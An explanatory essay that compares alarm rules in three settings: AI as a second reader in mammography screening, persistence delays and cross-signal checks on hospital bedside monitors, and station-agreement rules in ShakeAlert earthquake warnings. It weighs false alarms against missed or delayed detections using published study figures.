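AI could replace one of the readers, but whether this improves screening depends partly on how arbitrators respond to its alarms. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. The study paired the first reader's original verdict with either the second reader's original verdict or that of an AI system made by Google. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 3,449 cases from the human pairing and 5,283 from the pairing with AI.

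The records covered 39 months after each screening, long enough to include interval cancers and those found at the next round. The AI system could not process about 9% of the women's images, for example those showing implants. The following figures, calculated from the published rates, are for the remaining 45,602 women.

| Group | Women | Human pair, either flags | Human pair, after arbitration | Human and AI, either flags | Human and AI, after arbitration |
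|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

Before arbitration, the human-AI pair flagged 473 women with cancer, 17% more than the human pair's 403. After arbitration, the figures were 356 and 347, a difference of less than 3%. Warren and colleagues concluded that AI was not worse than a human second reader by more than their chosen margin of five percentage points, but that it did not lead to earlier detection.

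A study that stopped before arbitration would have made AI look much better. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* measured performance at that stage and found that using AI as the second reader raised cancer detection from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at sites that arbitrate all recalls. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that arbitration may remove much of that gain.

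The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 alarms that the AI system had raised on women without cancer. They also overruled its alarms on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round. The arbitrators therefore removed about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed.

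Not all 93 were clear mistakes by the arbitrators. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the women. For 36 of them, the AI system had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators rejected a mark on tissue where no cancer was later found. For 44, it had marked the cancer correctly, but for 20 of those it had also marked other areas, which may have distracted the arbitrators. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the system had marked only one.

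The arbitrators also had earlier mammograms for three-quarters of the 93 women, which the AI system didn't analyse. A suspicious area that looks the same as it did three years ago is less likely to be cancer, and readers often said that the earlier images had changed their decision. A lack of change is usually a good reason to overrule an alarm, but it can mislead readers when a tumour grows slowly.

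Arbitration was not very repeatable either. The original process had found all 352 cancers in the first row of the table, but the new arbitrators dismissed 26 of them in the human pairing. The first row therefore also favours the human pair, which flagged all 352 by definition. A cancer that only AI could have found would be in one of the other rows.

AI halved the number of ordinary readings but added arbitrations. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the centre that arbitrated every recall. The second increase was smaller because many of the cases AI flagged there would have gone to arbitration anyway. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

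AI can also flag cases for extra review after the usual readings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a centre where reviewers examined 1,345 cases flagged this way. They recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers, or four false recalls for each cancer. A stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers, so finding the eleventh required 449 more reviews. As in England, the count excludes any cancers among the 1,290 women whom the reviewers did not recall.

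The number of extra recalls needed to avoid an interval cancer also varies with age. AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* reports an overall estimate of 80 to 84 additional recalls for each interval cancer avoided. The figure was 55 to 58 for women aged 65 to 69, and 89 to 96 for those aged 50 to 54. A programme that applies the same recall threshold at every age therefore makes more false recalls for each interval cancer it prevents in younger women.

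### A randomised trial of who gets a second reader

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI decided which mammograms needed a second reader. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. This is a cascade like those built from AI monitors, except that a person still examined every case.

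Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported cancer rates by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 examinations with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 with a lower score. If a second reader adds one cancer for every ten that the first finds, roughly as in England, finding one extra cancer would take about 140 second readings in the highest group and about 50,000 in the lowest.

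The next table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the interval cancer rates from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
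| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Counting interval cancers addresses the main weakness of the English records, because a cancer that readers dismissed can still appear in the results. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore stayed within that limit with 44% fewer readings, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

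Gommers and colleagues also report a statistically significant rise in the detection rate, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of this rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of those but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers hadn't fallen, the detection rate would still have risen to about 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

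In the trial, the AI system chose who got a second reader, showed readers its risk scores and, for scores of 8 and above, marked suspicious areas. Readers were told to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. We can't tell how much of the result came from the choice of who got a second reader, the marks or the readers' knowledge of the scores.

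MASAI did not compare ways of settling disagreements either, so it can't show whether arbitration is better than recalling a woman when either reader asks. In both groups, readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists, and the second reader could see the first one's verdict. The trial also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre.

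Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to Warren and colleagues' question by replacing one of two radiologists with AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a plausible range from no difference to 9% more. The review calculates an average effect across ScreenTrustCAD, MASAI and a Korean study of AI support for single readers, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

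### Days of waiting and years between screenings

Arbitration takes time, but there is little evidence on how much. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*, describe a weekly meeting at a hospital breast unit in Bath. That unit saw women who already had symptoms, so its schedule is only an indirect guide to screening. Radiology Business reports that the Irish screening programme held "biweekly" consensus meetings of three to five radiologists. This could mean twice a week or every two weeks, so a case would wait at most about two weeks for the next meeting.

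A two-week delay makes little difference for most breast tumours. A tumour that doubles in volume every five months, for example, grows by about 3% in volume and 1% in diameter in one week, and by about 7% and 2% in two weeks. Some tumours grow faster, and a queue for arbitration could add further weeks. Longer delays could become a problem at a centre where AI more than doubles the number of arbitrations, particularly as the UK already has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs.

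A wrong dismissal can delay diagnosis far longer. The next English screening is three years away, and in that time the same tumour would double in volume about seven times, growing from 10 mm across to more than 50 mm if nobody noticed it sooner. In the earlier inequality for when waiting is worthwhile, the harm added during the wait is therefore small, and the harm from real alarms that the second check dismisses matters much more. Speeding up arbitration from a week to a day would make it only slightly safer. Letting arbitrators take longer over the doubtful cases, or inviting some of the women they dismiss to return after a year instead of three, could help more.

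## Hospital studies of alarms that must persist before they sound

Hospitals delay many bedside alarms, often by 5 to 15 seconds, because readings so often return to normal before anyone could act. A patient whose heart has stopped may die within minutes, so waiting is riskier here than for most breast tumours, where a week's wait for arbitration makes little difference.

### Many limits on one patient

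A bedside monitor tracks several signals at once. Electrodes on the chest record the heart's electrical activity (the ECG), a clip on the finger measures the pulse and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen), and a cuff or a tube in an artery measures blood pressure. Each signal has its own limits, and crossing any of them sounds an alarm, so the monitor uses an any-alarm rule.

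*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) describes an intensive care unit whose monitors had twelve default limits, including a heart rate above 120 or below 50, an oxygen saturation below 88%, and six limits on arterial pressure. The monitors raised about 6.5 alarms per bed per hour. Even if each of twelve limits produced a false alarm in only 5% of hours, independently of the others, a patient would have at least one false alarm in 46% of hours.

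*Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* (Sowan, Reed and Staggers, 2016) includes part of the alarm log of a cardiac intensive care unit. One patient's monitor raised at least four alarms within two minutes. Two were for a pulmonary artery pressure of 18, above the limit of 16, one was for a blood pressure of 170, above the limit of 160, and one was for irregular extra heartbeats. In another bed, a top-priority alarm for low oxygen ended after seven seconds.

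Hospitals can reduce such alarms by requiring a reading to stay beyond its limit for some time, or a second signal to support it. An extra ten-second delay would have prevented the seven-second oxygen alarm. But the log doesn't show whether the patient was briefly short of oxygen or the sensor had slipped, and most studies of alarm delays lack this information too.

### How many alarms a delay removes

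Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit*, observed an intensive care unit for 200 hours and recorded 1,214 alarms. They classed 23% as effective and 36% as ineffective, and staff ignored the other 41%. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds. Delaying alarms by 14 seconds would have removed 50% of the ignored and ineffective ones, and delaying them by 19 seconds would have removed 67%.

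With the 19-second delay, about 310 ignored or ineffective alarms would have remained. If all of the roughly 280 effective alarms had lasted long enough to sound, they would have made up nearly half of the remaining alarms, but each would have come 19 seconds later.

Two later studies estimated the effect for each signal. *Understanding the “alarm problem” associated with continuous physiologic monitoring* (McGrath, Perreard and colleagues, 2022) used more than 150,000 hours of readings from general wards. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) analysed alarms from 562 patients in operating rooms in Helsinki. The table compares delaying an alarm with widening its limit.

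| Study and signal | Alarms removed by the delay | Alarms removed by a wider limit |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath, low oxygen | 71% (15 seconds) | 88% (limit from 88% to 80%) |
| McGrath, slow pulse | 81% (15 seconds) | 95% (from 60 to 50 beats a minute) |
| McGrath, fast pulse | 80% (15 seconds) | 93% (from 120 to 140 beats a minute) |
| Jämsä, low oxygen | 42% (10 more seconds) | 30% (from 90% to 88%) |
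| Jämsä, slow heart rate | 55% (10 more seconds) | 82% (from 40 to 35 beats a minute) |
| Jämsä, low blood pressure | 11% (10 more seconds) | 68% (from 80 to 75 mmHg) |

The delay did little to reduce blood pressure alarms because a cuff takes one measurement at a time. The alarm stays on until the next measurement or until someone silences it, and the average low-pressure alarm lasted more than two minutes. Waiting ten seconds therefore adds no evidence. To confirm a low pressure, the monitor would have to inflate the cuff again.

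The real delay can also be longer than the stated one. The Helsinki monitors averaged oxygen readings over 12 seconds and then waited 5 seconds before sounding. With a further 10-second delay, a patient whose oxygen fell just below the limit could wait up to 27 seconds for an alarm. On the wards that McGrath and colleagues studied, a low-oxygen alarm sounded at the bedside after 15 seconds. The system paged the patient's nurse 15 seconds later and other staff a minute after that, 90 seconds after the problem began.

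This sequence spares most staff from brief alarms. McGrath and colleagues estimated that typical intensive care settings with no delay would have produced 83 alarms per patient per day of monitoring. Only 28.5 of these would have lasted long enough to page the nurse, and 3.3 long enough to page the others. The hospital's wider limits and 15-second delay would have reduced the 83 alarms to 4.2. A nurse would have heard roughly 10 alarms in a 12-hour shift instead of 185.

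These estimates come from replaying recorded readings, and McGrath and colleagues excluded the 30% of oxygen recordings in which staff had changed the default alarm limits. Those patients may have had unusually low or unstable oxygen, so the delay might have affected them differently.

Jämsä and colleagues call their reductions hypothetical maximums. They chose ten seconds partly because no drug could bring a reading back to normal that quickly, so a shorter alarm probably ended by itself. But some real problems are just as brief. A persistence rule would suppress a momentary alarm for a missing heartbeat, which may be important for a patient with heart disease.

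### Patients who hover around the limit

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration tried longer delays on recordings from 962 intensive care patients (*Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016). Even with a 15-second delay and an alarm limit of 90% oxygen saturation, about 71% of the falls in oxygen that set off an alarm ended within a minute. With a 45-second delay and a limit of 84%, only 8.5% ended that quickly.

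With a longer delay, sustained falls therefore make up a larger share of the alarms that sound, but the monitor may also miss a patient who is slowly getting worse. In these simulations, the timer restarted whenever oxygen rose above the limit. If a patient's reading repeatedly spends 12 seconds below the limit and then 3 seconds above it, an alarm with a 15-second delay never sounds, even though the patient is below the limit 80% of the time. Lansdowne and colleagues note that a deteriorating patient's oxygen may fluctuate around the limit in this way. A monitor that measured the share of the last minute spent below the limit would detect this pattern.

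In the same study, 10% of patients accounted for 57% of the alarms at the 15-second setting. A hospital could lengthen the delay for those patients alone, but it would first have to find out why their alarms sound so often, because a loose sensor and failing lungs can both cause frequent alarms.

### Checking one signal against another

A second signal can reveal a false alarm without a delay if the monitor is already recording that signal. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a public competition to write programs that identify false alarms this way for five life-threatening heart rhythms. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from intensive care monitors in four hospitals, and experts judged which were real. Competitors developed their programs on 750 of these alarms. The organisers kept the other 500 for testing, and 343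 of those were false.

If an electrode comes loose and the ECG goes flat, the monitor reports asystole, meaning no heartbeat for at least four seconds. The alarm is false if the finger clip still shows a clear pulse of 70 beats a minute.

*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) explains the organisers' sample program, which used this idea. The program checked whether the blood pressure signal was clean enough to trust, or checked the finger pulse if there was no blood pressure signal. It suppressed the alarm only if a clean signal gave a heart rate that contradicted the alarm, so it did not suppress the alarm when the signal was noisy. This default is essential for asystole, because a stopped heart produces no clean pulse wave. A program that required a clean second signal to confirm the alarm would suppress it when the heart had really stopped.

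Some competitors also used voting rules to find heartbeats. In *False alarm reduction in critical care*, Clifford describes an entry that ran 20 heartbeat detectors on the ECG, blood pressure and pulse signals. For asystole alarms, it counted a heartbeat if any detector found one. For other alarms, at least two detectors had to agree. An asystole alarm therefore stood only if the detectors unanimously found no heartbeat.

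The score gave extra weight to suppressing a real alarm:

score = 100 × right decisions / (right decisions + false alarms kept + 5 × real alarms suppressed).

Letting every test alarm sound would have scored 31.4, and suppressing all of them 30.4. The winning program, by Plešinger's team, scored 81.4. It suppressed 88% of false alarms but also 8% of real ones, or about 24 false alarms for each real one. A hospital that considered missing one real alarm worse than hearing 24 false ones would do better to let every alarm sound. Many hospitals would probably accept more than 24 false alarms to avoid missing a real one when the patient's heart may have stopped.

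Combining the programs helped only after the organisers removed the poor ones. A majority vote of all 38 final entries scored 60.2, well below the ten best programs. A vote of the 13 that had done best on the training data scored 84.3. But the organisers chose the number 13 after seeing the test results, so this score is probably a little too high.

How much checking an alarm needs also depends on its type. In the test set, 90 of 102 asystole alarms were false, but only 5 of 73 alarms for an extremely fast heart rate were. Delaying all the fast-rate alarms for confirmation would hold back 68 real alarms to remove 5 false ones. Alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, were the hardest to judge. Clifford explains that when this rhythm occurs at lower heart rates, the other signals look closer to normal and are less useful for confirming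 it.

### What another 30 seconds added

The competition had a second event in which programs could also use the 30 seconds of data after each alarm. The table shows results for four teams and for the vote of 13 programs.

| Entry | Real alarms kept, at once | False alarms suppressed, at once | Score, at once | Real alarms kept, after 30 seconds | False alarms suppressed, after 30 seconds | Score, after 30 seconds |
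|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger's team | 92% | 88% | 81.4 | 95% | 88% | 85.0 |
| Kalidas and Tamil | 94% | 82% | 79.4 | 94% | 86% | 81.9 |
| Couto's team | 89% | 91% | 79.0 | 88% | 92% | 78.3 |
| Fallet's team | 94% | 77% | 76.1 | 99% | 80% | 85.0 |
| Vote of 13 programs | 94% | 90% | 84.3 | 94% | 94% | 87.0 |

Among the nine leading entries, the median gain from the extra data was about two points, and three entries did slightly worse with it. The share of real alarms that Fallet's program suppressed fell from 6% to 1%. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes a larger drop, from 8% to 1%, but the 8% comes from a different program, Plešinger's.

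Even that comparison is rough, because the organisers tested immediate decisions on all 500 alarms but delayed decisions on only 250. If those 250 included half of the real alarms, Fallet's 1% represents a single alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

At face value, waiting made Fallet's program much safer. With the test set's mix of alarms, the program would suppress about 28 false alarms for each real one if it decided at once, and about 175 if it waited. Waiting would save 5 in every 100 real alarms from suppression, but nearly all the others would sound 30 seconds later. If that delay made treatment too late for more than about 6% of patients with real alarms, waiting would do more harm than good. This limit assumes that a miss is as bad as five false alarms. It falls only to about 5% if a miss is as bad as 500, because it depends mainly on how many real alarms waiting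 saves from suppression. For Plešinger's program, the limit is about 3%.

The competition's score has no penalty for delay, so its results can't show whether a real hospital would stay below these limits. The inequality for when waiting is worthwhile must also include the harm from delay. The standard that the competition followed requires an alarm within 10 seconds of the start of the event, so waiting another 30 seconds could mean the alarm sounds 40 seconds after the start. Clifford and colleagues call such a wait debatable but suggest reconsidering the standard. A hospital could also wait only when the second signal leaves an alarm in doubt, and sound the others immediately.

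The test cases were probably easier than ordinary ones, because the organisers included an alarm only if at least two-thirds of its reviewers agreed on whether it was real. They also started from alarms the monitors had already raised, so the results don't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

### How too many alarms lead to missed hazards

A delay of a few seconds may be worthwhile if it makes nurses respond minutes sooner to the alarms that remain. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues measured response times by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, and recorded 5,070 alarms. They called an alarm non-actionable if it needed no treatment or consultation, even if the reading was correct. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87% were non-actionable in intensive care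 and 99% on an ordinary ward.

The researchers then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room. The table groups these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Unit and earlier non-actionable alarms | Half of alarms answered within | 90% answered within |
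|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes |
| Intensive care, 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes |
| Ward, 0 to 29 | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Ward, 30 to 79 | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| Ward, 80 or more | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, responses became slower at every level of exposure. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The groups with the most alarms had only 27 responses in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

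An any-alarm rule can therefore detect more hazards and still save fewer patients. Suppose a hazard needs a response within eight minutes. Intensive care nurses answered 75% of alarms within that time after fewer than 30 non-actionable alarms, but only about 54% after 30 to 79. In the earlier three-monitor example, the any-alarm rule detected 99% of hazards and the majority rule 90%. If the any-alarm rule's extra false alarms raised the number of non-actionable alarms from below 30 to between 30 and 79, nurses would respond in time to about 54% of hazards, compared with 67% under the majority rule.

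This calculation assumes that the earlier alarms caused the slower responses. Bonafide and colleagues consider alarm fatigue a possible explanation, but their sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse may also have responded slowly because she knew the child kept dislodging a sensor, which could have been reasonable.

Nurses also seem to consider the type of alarm. Bonafide led a later study at the same hospital in which only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others. A 30-second delay would add about 40% to the response time for lethal rhythms and 5% to the response time for other alarms, so the case for waiting is weakest for the alarms that nurses already answer quickly.

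The later study also found that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. Bonafide and colleagues suggested that fatigue built up over months or years may matter more than the alarms of the last few hours. If so, nurses on a ward that introduced alarm delays might not respond faster for some time.

Staff may also disable alarms that sound too often. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* describes nurses who ignored the monitors because they could not tell real alarms from false ones. Some set the limits very high or low, or switched the alarms off. Sowan and colleagues found one monitor whose emergency oxygen alarm would sound only below 50%. They call this limit unsafe, but the log doesn't record why someone chose it. After such changes, a monitor may not sound for a real hazard. Sowan and colleagues cite 566 alarm-related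 deaths in a US government database, but that total doesn't separate alarm fatigue from other causes.

Researchers have not established that fewer alarms would reduce fatigue, though it is plausible. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025), Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether removing non-actionable alarms would improve nurses' responses. A questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue had only recently become available, and no one had used it to test a remedy in intensive care.

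### Trials that measure what happens to patients

Researchers would have to compare similar patients whose alarms have different delays to find out whether a delay harms patients, but recent randomised trials have tested other changes. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* compared about 400 surgical patients whose continuous readings were visible to staff with about 400 whose readings were hidden. Patients with visible readings spent a median of 71 minutes per 48 hours with oxygen saturation below 90%, compared with 104 minutes for those with hidden readings. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the reduction was 14%, with a plausible range from 5% to 22%. There was no clear difference between the groups in blood pressure or heart rate.

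That result suggests continuous monitoring can help staff shorten periods of low oxygen. It doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if every alarm came 15 seconds later. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes the plan for a London trial of 200 patients, which also compares alerts with no alerts.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* describes another trial, of alarms that warn staff when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Researchers randomly assigned 18 wards to reduce or stop their use of these alarms at different times, and the main outcome was the rate of falls. A hospital could test alarm delays in the same way, by assigning wards to shorter or longer delays and counting late rescues.

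Ruppel and colleagues looked for harm when they tested software that prompts nurses to adjust a patient's alarm limits. The software reduced the alarms it covered by about 5%. The researchers reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none linked to alarms among 677 patients before the unit began using the software or 659 after. But even with no cases among 659 patients, the true rate could be as high as about one in 220. The unit had lengthened its oxygen alarm delay from 10 to 15 seconds before the study began, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the longer delay.

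Serious harm from a late alarm is rare enough that a trial would need to be very large. If five patients in 1,000 suffered such harm with a short delay and six in 1,000 with a longer one, researchers would need about 86,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole wards instead of individual patients would require even more patients.

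## Earthquake alerts that require several stations to agree

The effect of delaying an earthquake alert is easier to calculate than the number of patients harmed by a 15-second alarm delay. Damaging waves spread at a roughly constant speed, so every second of delay leaves a wider area without warning.

As Piedmont Exedra's *Too close for comfort?* explains, an earthquake's first waves, called P-waves, travel through rock at about 6 km per second and usually don't cause strong shaking. The S-waves that follow do more damage but travel at only about 3.5 km per second. ShakeAlert, the warning system that the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, uses this difference in speed. Seismometers near the source detect the P-waves, software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and phones sound an alarm, ideally before the S-waves arrive.

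### Why one station isn't enough

Seismometers also pick up construction work and big trucks, ShakeAlert scientist Jeffrey McGuire says in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*. ShakeAlert therefore waits for several stations to agree. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first detection almost always comes from a program called EPIC, which needs P-wave arrivals at four or more stations. This is a k-of-n rule with k = 4, but the four arrival times must also fit a single earthquake. A false trigger from an hour ago therefore doesn't count, although it would under the k-th-alarm rule.

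If stations err independently, requiring one more to agree makes false alerts far rarer. Suppose that 20 stations in a region each trigger falsely once a day, and that the software treats triggers within ten seconds of each other as one event. If one station were enough to raise an alert, there would be 20 false alerts a day. If two had to agree, there would be a false alert about every three weeks, with three about every 60 years, and with four about every 90,000 years.

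A shared fault makes false alerts much more likely. If one fault makes three stations trigger together, a single unrelated trigger from the other 17 provides the fourth needed for an alert. The chance of one within ten seconds before or after is about 1 in 250, so if such a fault happened once a month, there would be a false alert about every 20 years.

### What the fourth station costs

Biasi and Stubailo (2020), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning Time-to-Alert Improvements in California*, calculated the earliest an alert could arrive in different parts of the state. They took the time P-waves need to reach the fourth station, then added 1.0 second to transmit the data, 0.7 seconds to detect the earthquake and decide on an alert, and 1.0 second to deliver it.

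The delay depends on how far apart the stations are. USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* for extending ShakeAlert to Alaska proposes stations 10 km apart in cities and 40 km apart in areas that are neither urban nor near an earthquake source that endangers a population centre. In the following example, the stations form a square grid, and a very shallow earthquake begins a quarter of the way along the diagonal of one square.

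| | Stations 10 km apart | Stations 40 km apart |
|---|---|---|
| P-waves reach the nearest station | 0.6 s | 2.4 s |
| P-waves reach the fourth station | 1.8 s | 7.1 s |
| Alert arrives if one station is enough | 3.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Alert arrives if the rule needs four | 4.5 s | 9.8 s |
| Radius without warning, one station | 12 km | 18 km |
| Radius without warning, four stations | 16 km | 34 km |

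Waiting for the fourth station delays the alert by 1.2 seconds in the dense network and 4.7 seconds in the sparse one. Each second of delay adds 3.5 km to the radius of the zone without warning, so the radius grows by about 4 km in the dense network and 16.5 km in the sparse one. The zone's area nearly doubles in the first case and nearly quadruples in the second. For an earthquake that starts 10 km down, the delays are shorter, at 0.7 and 4.4 seconds, because even the nearest station is at least 10 km from the source.

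Real alerts take somewhat longer. McGuire and colleagues report that ShakeAlert typically publishes its first alert 4 to 6 seconds after an earthquake begins in densely instrumented areas. The wait can be much longer in Nevada, at the edge of the network. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2024) describes a magnitude 5.7 earthquake east of Carson City. The first message came after 16.3 seconds, when the strongest shaking had already spread 58 km. Carson City, 63 km from the epicentre, had about two seconds before that shaking arrived, minus the time needed to deliver the alert.

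Two seconds is too short for people to drop to the ground, take cover and hold on, which takes 5 to 15 seconds according to research that McGuire and colleagues cite. They estimate that alerts generally come too late within roughly 30 km of the epicentre. In their test recordings of earthquakes on land, about 70% of the places with the most violent shaking were within that distance. Because a late alarm counts as a miss, ShakeAlert misses most of the worst shaking in such earthquakes even when it detects them correctly.

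In a dense network, acting on one station instead of four would save only about a second. Faster delivery could save more. McGuire and colleagues report delivery times of 2 to 5 seconds for the MyShake phone app, and 4 seconds to tens of seconds for the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts in a 2019 test. Some internet connections deliver alerts in under a second. The case for requiring fewer stations is stronger where stations are far apart, but false triggers are also harder to catch there because there are fewer nearby stations to check them against.

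### Waiting longer where there is more time

Four stations may be enough to show that an earthquake has begun, but they often give a poor estimate of its size. In August 2026, a Chinese laboratory's network sent out an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan five seconds after it began. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the network's estimate fell to 6.4 one second later and 3.7 a second after that. The official magnitude was 4.7. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the alarming message, but in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, the wait would have widened the zone without warning by 7 km.

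ShakeAlert now delays alerts only for distant users. For the first five seconds after the initial alert, it sends no alerts more than 100 km from the epicentre or the estimated fault rupture. S-waves take nearly 29 seconds to travel 100 km, so a five-second delay matters less to people at that distance than to people at 30 km.

This Alert Pause has prevented some unnecessary alerts. The first estimate for a 2023 earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4, but it fell to 5.5 during the five-second pause, so no emergency alerts went to Sacramento. Near Ojai that year, the estimate fell from 6.0 to 5.7, still well above the true 5.1. The pause spared app users in San Diego, Fresno and Salinas an alert.

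### False and missed alerts since 2019

Kohler, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert 2.0*, tested an earlier version on recordings of past earthquakes. For magnitude 5 and above, 8% of alerts were false and the system missed 16% of earthquakes. Including earthquakes down to magnitude 3.5 raised these figures to 10% and 36.7%. Only 25 test cases were magnitude 5 or above, so 16% means four misses, and the true miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 36%.

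The test counted an alert as false unless it matched an earthquake to within 100 km in location, 15 seconds in time and two units in magnitude. If the system detected a real earthquake but located it more than 100 km away, the result could therefore be both a false alert and a miss.

The number of false alerts depends heavily on this definition. In *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system*, Lux, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined 95 events from the live system that reached the public alerting threshold of magnitude 4.5 between October 2019 and September 2023. Seven counted as false under a similar definition, but six of those were real earthquakes that the system had put in the wrong place, mostly at the edges of the network. Only the seventh had no earthquake behind it. The system also located three earthquakes so badly that they counted as missed, and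 produced no solution for four others.

Published totals vary with what is counted. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* lists 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes for the same period, including five whose magnitude the system underestimated. It adds that alerts sent through the Wireless Emergency Alerts system often arrived after shaking had started.

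Since then, ShakeAlert has had a harder test, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that EPIC produced its first solution after 15 seconds. One station had triggered early for a spurious reason, and its error happened to keep the estimated location, and therefore the magnitude, accurate.

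### When false alerts are worth having

The station rule is meant to prevent alerts for earthquakes that don't exist. More unnecessary alerts come from real earthquakes, because it is hard to predict how strongly they will shake a particular place. Minson, Baltay and colleagues studied a hypothetical system that immediately knows every earthquake's magnitude and extent in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019). Even this system raises false alerts and misses damaging shaking, because shaking varies by about a factor of two around the best prediction.

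Minson and colleagues asked how readily a user should act on such predictions. Let r be the cost of preventable damage divided by the cost of the protective action. The share of loss that alerts prevent is then

detection rate × [1 − 1/(r × share of alerts that are real)].

The next table applies this formula to their simulated earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds a fifth of gravity.

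| Act if the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Loss prevented if r = 100 | Loss prevented if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | about 84% | 79% | 80% | about 4% |

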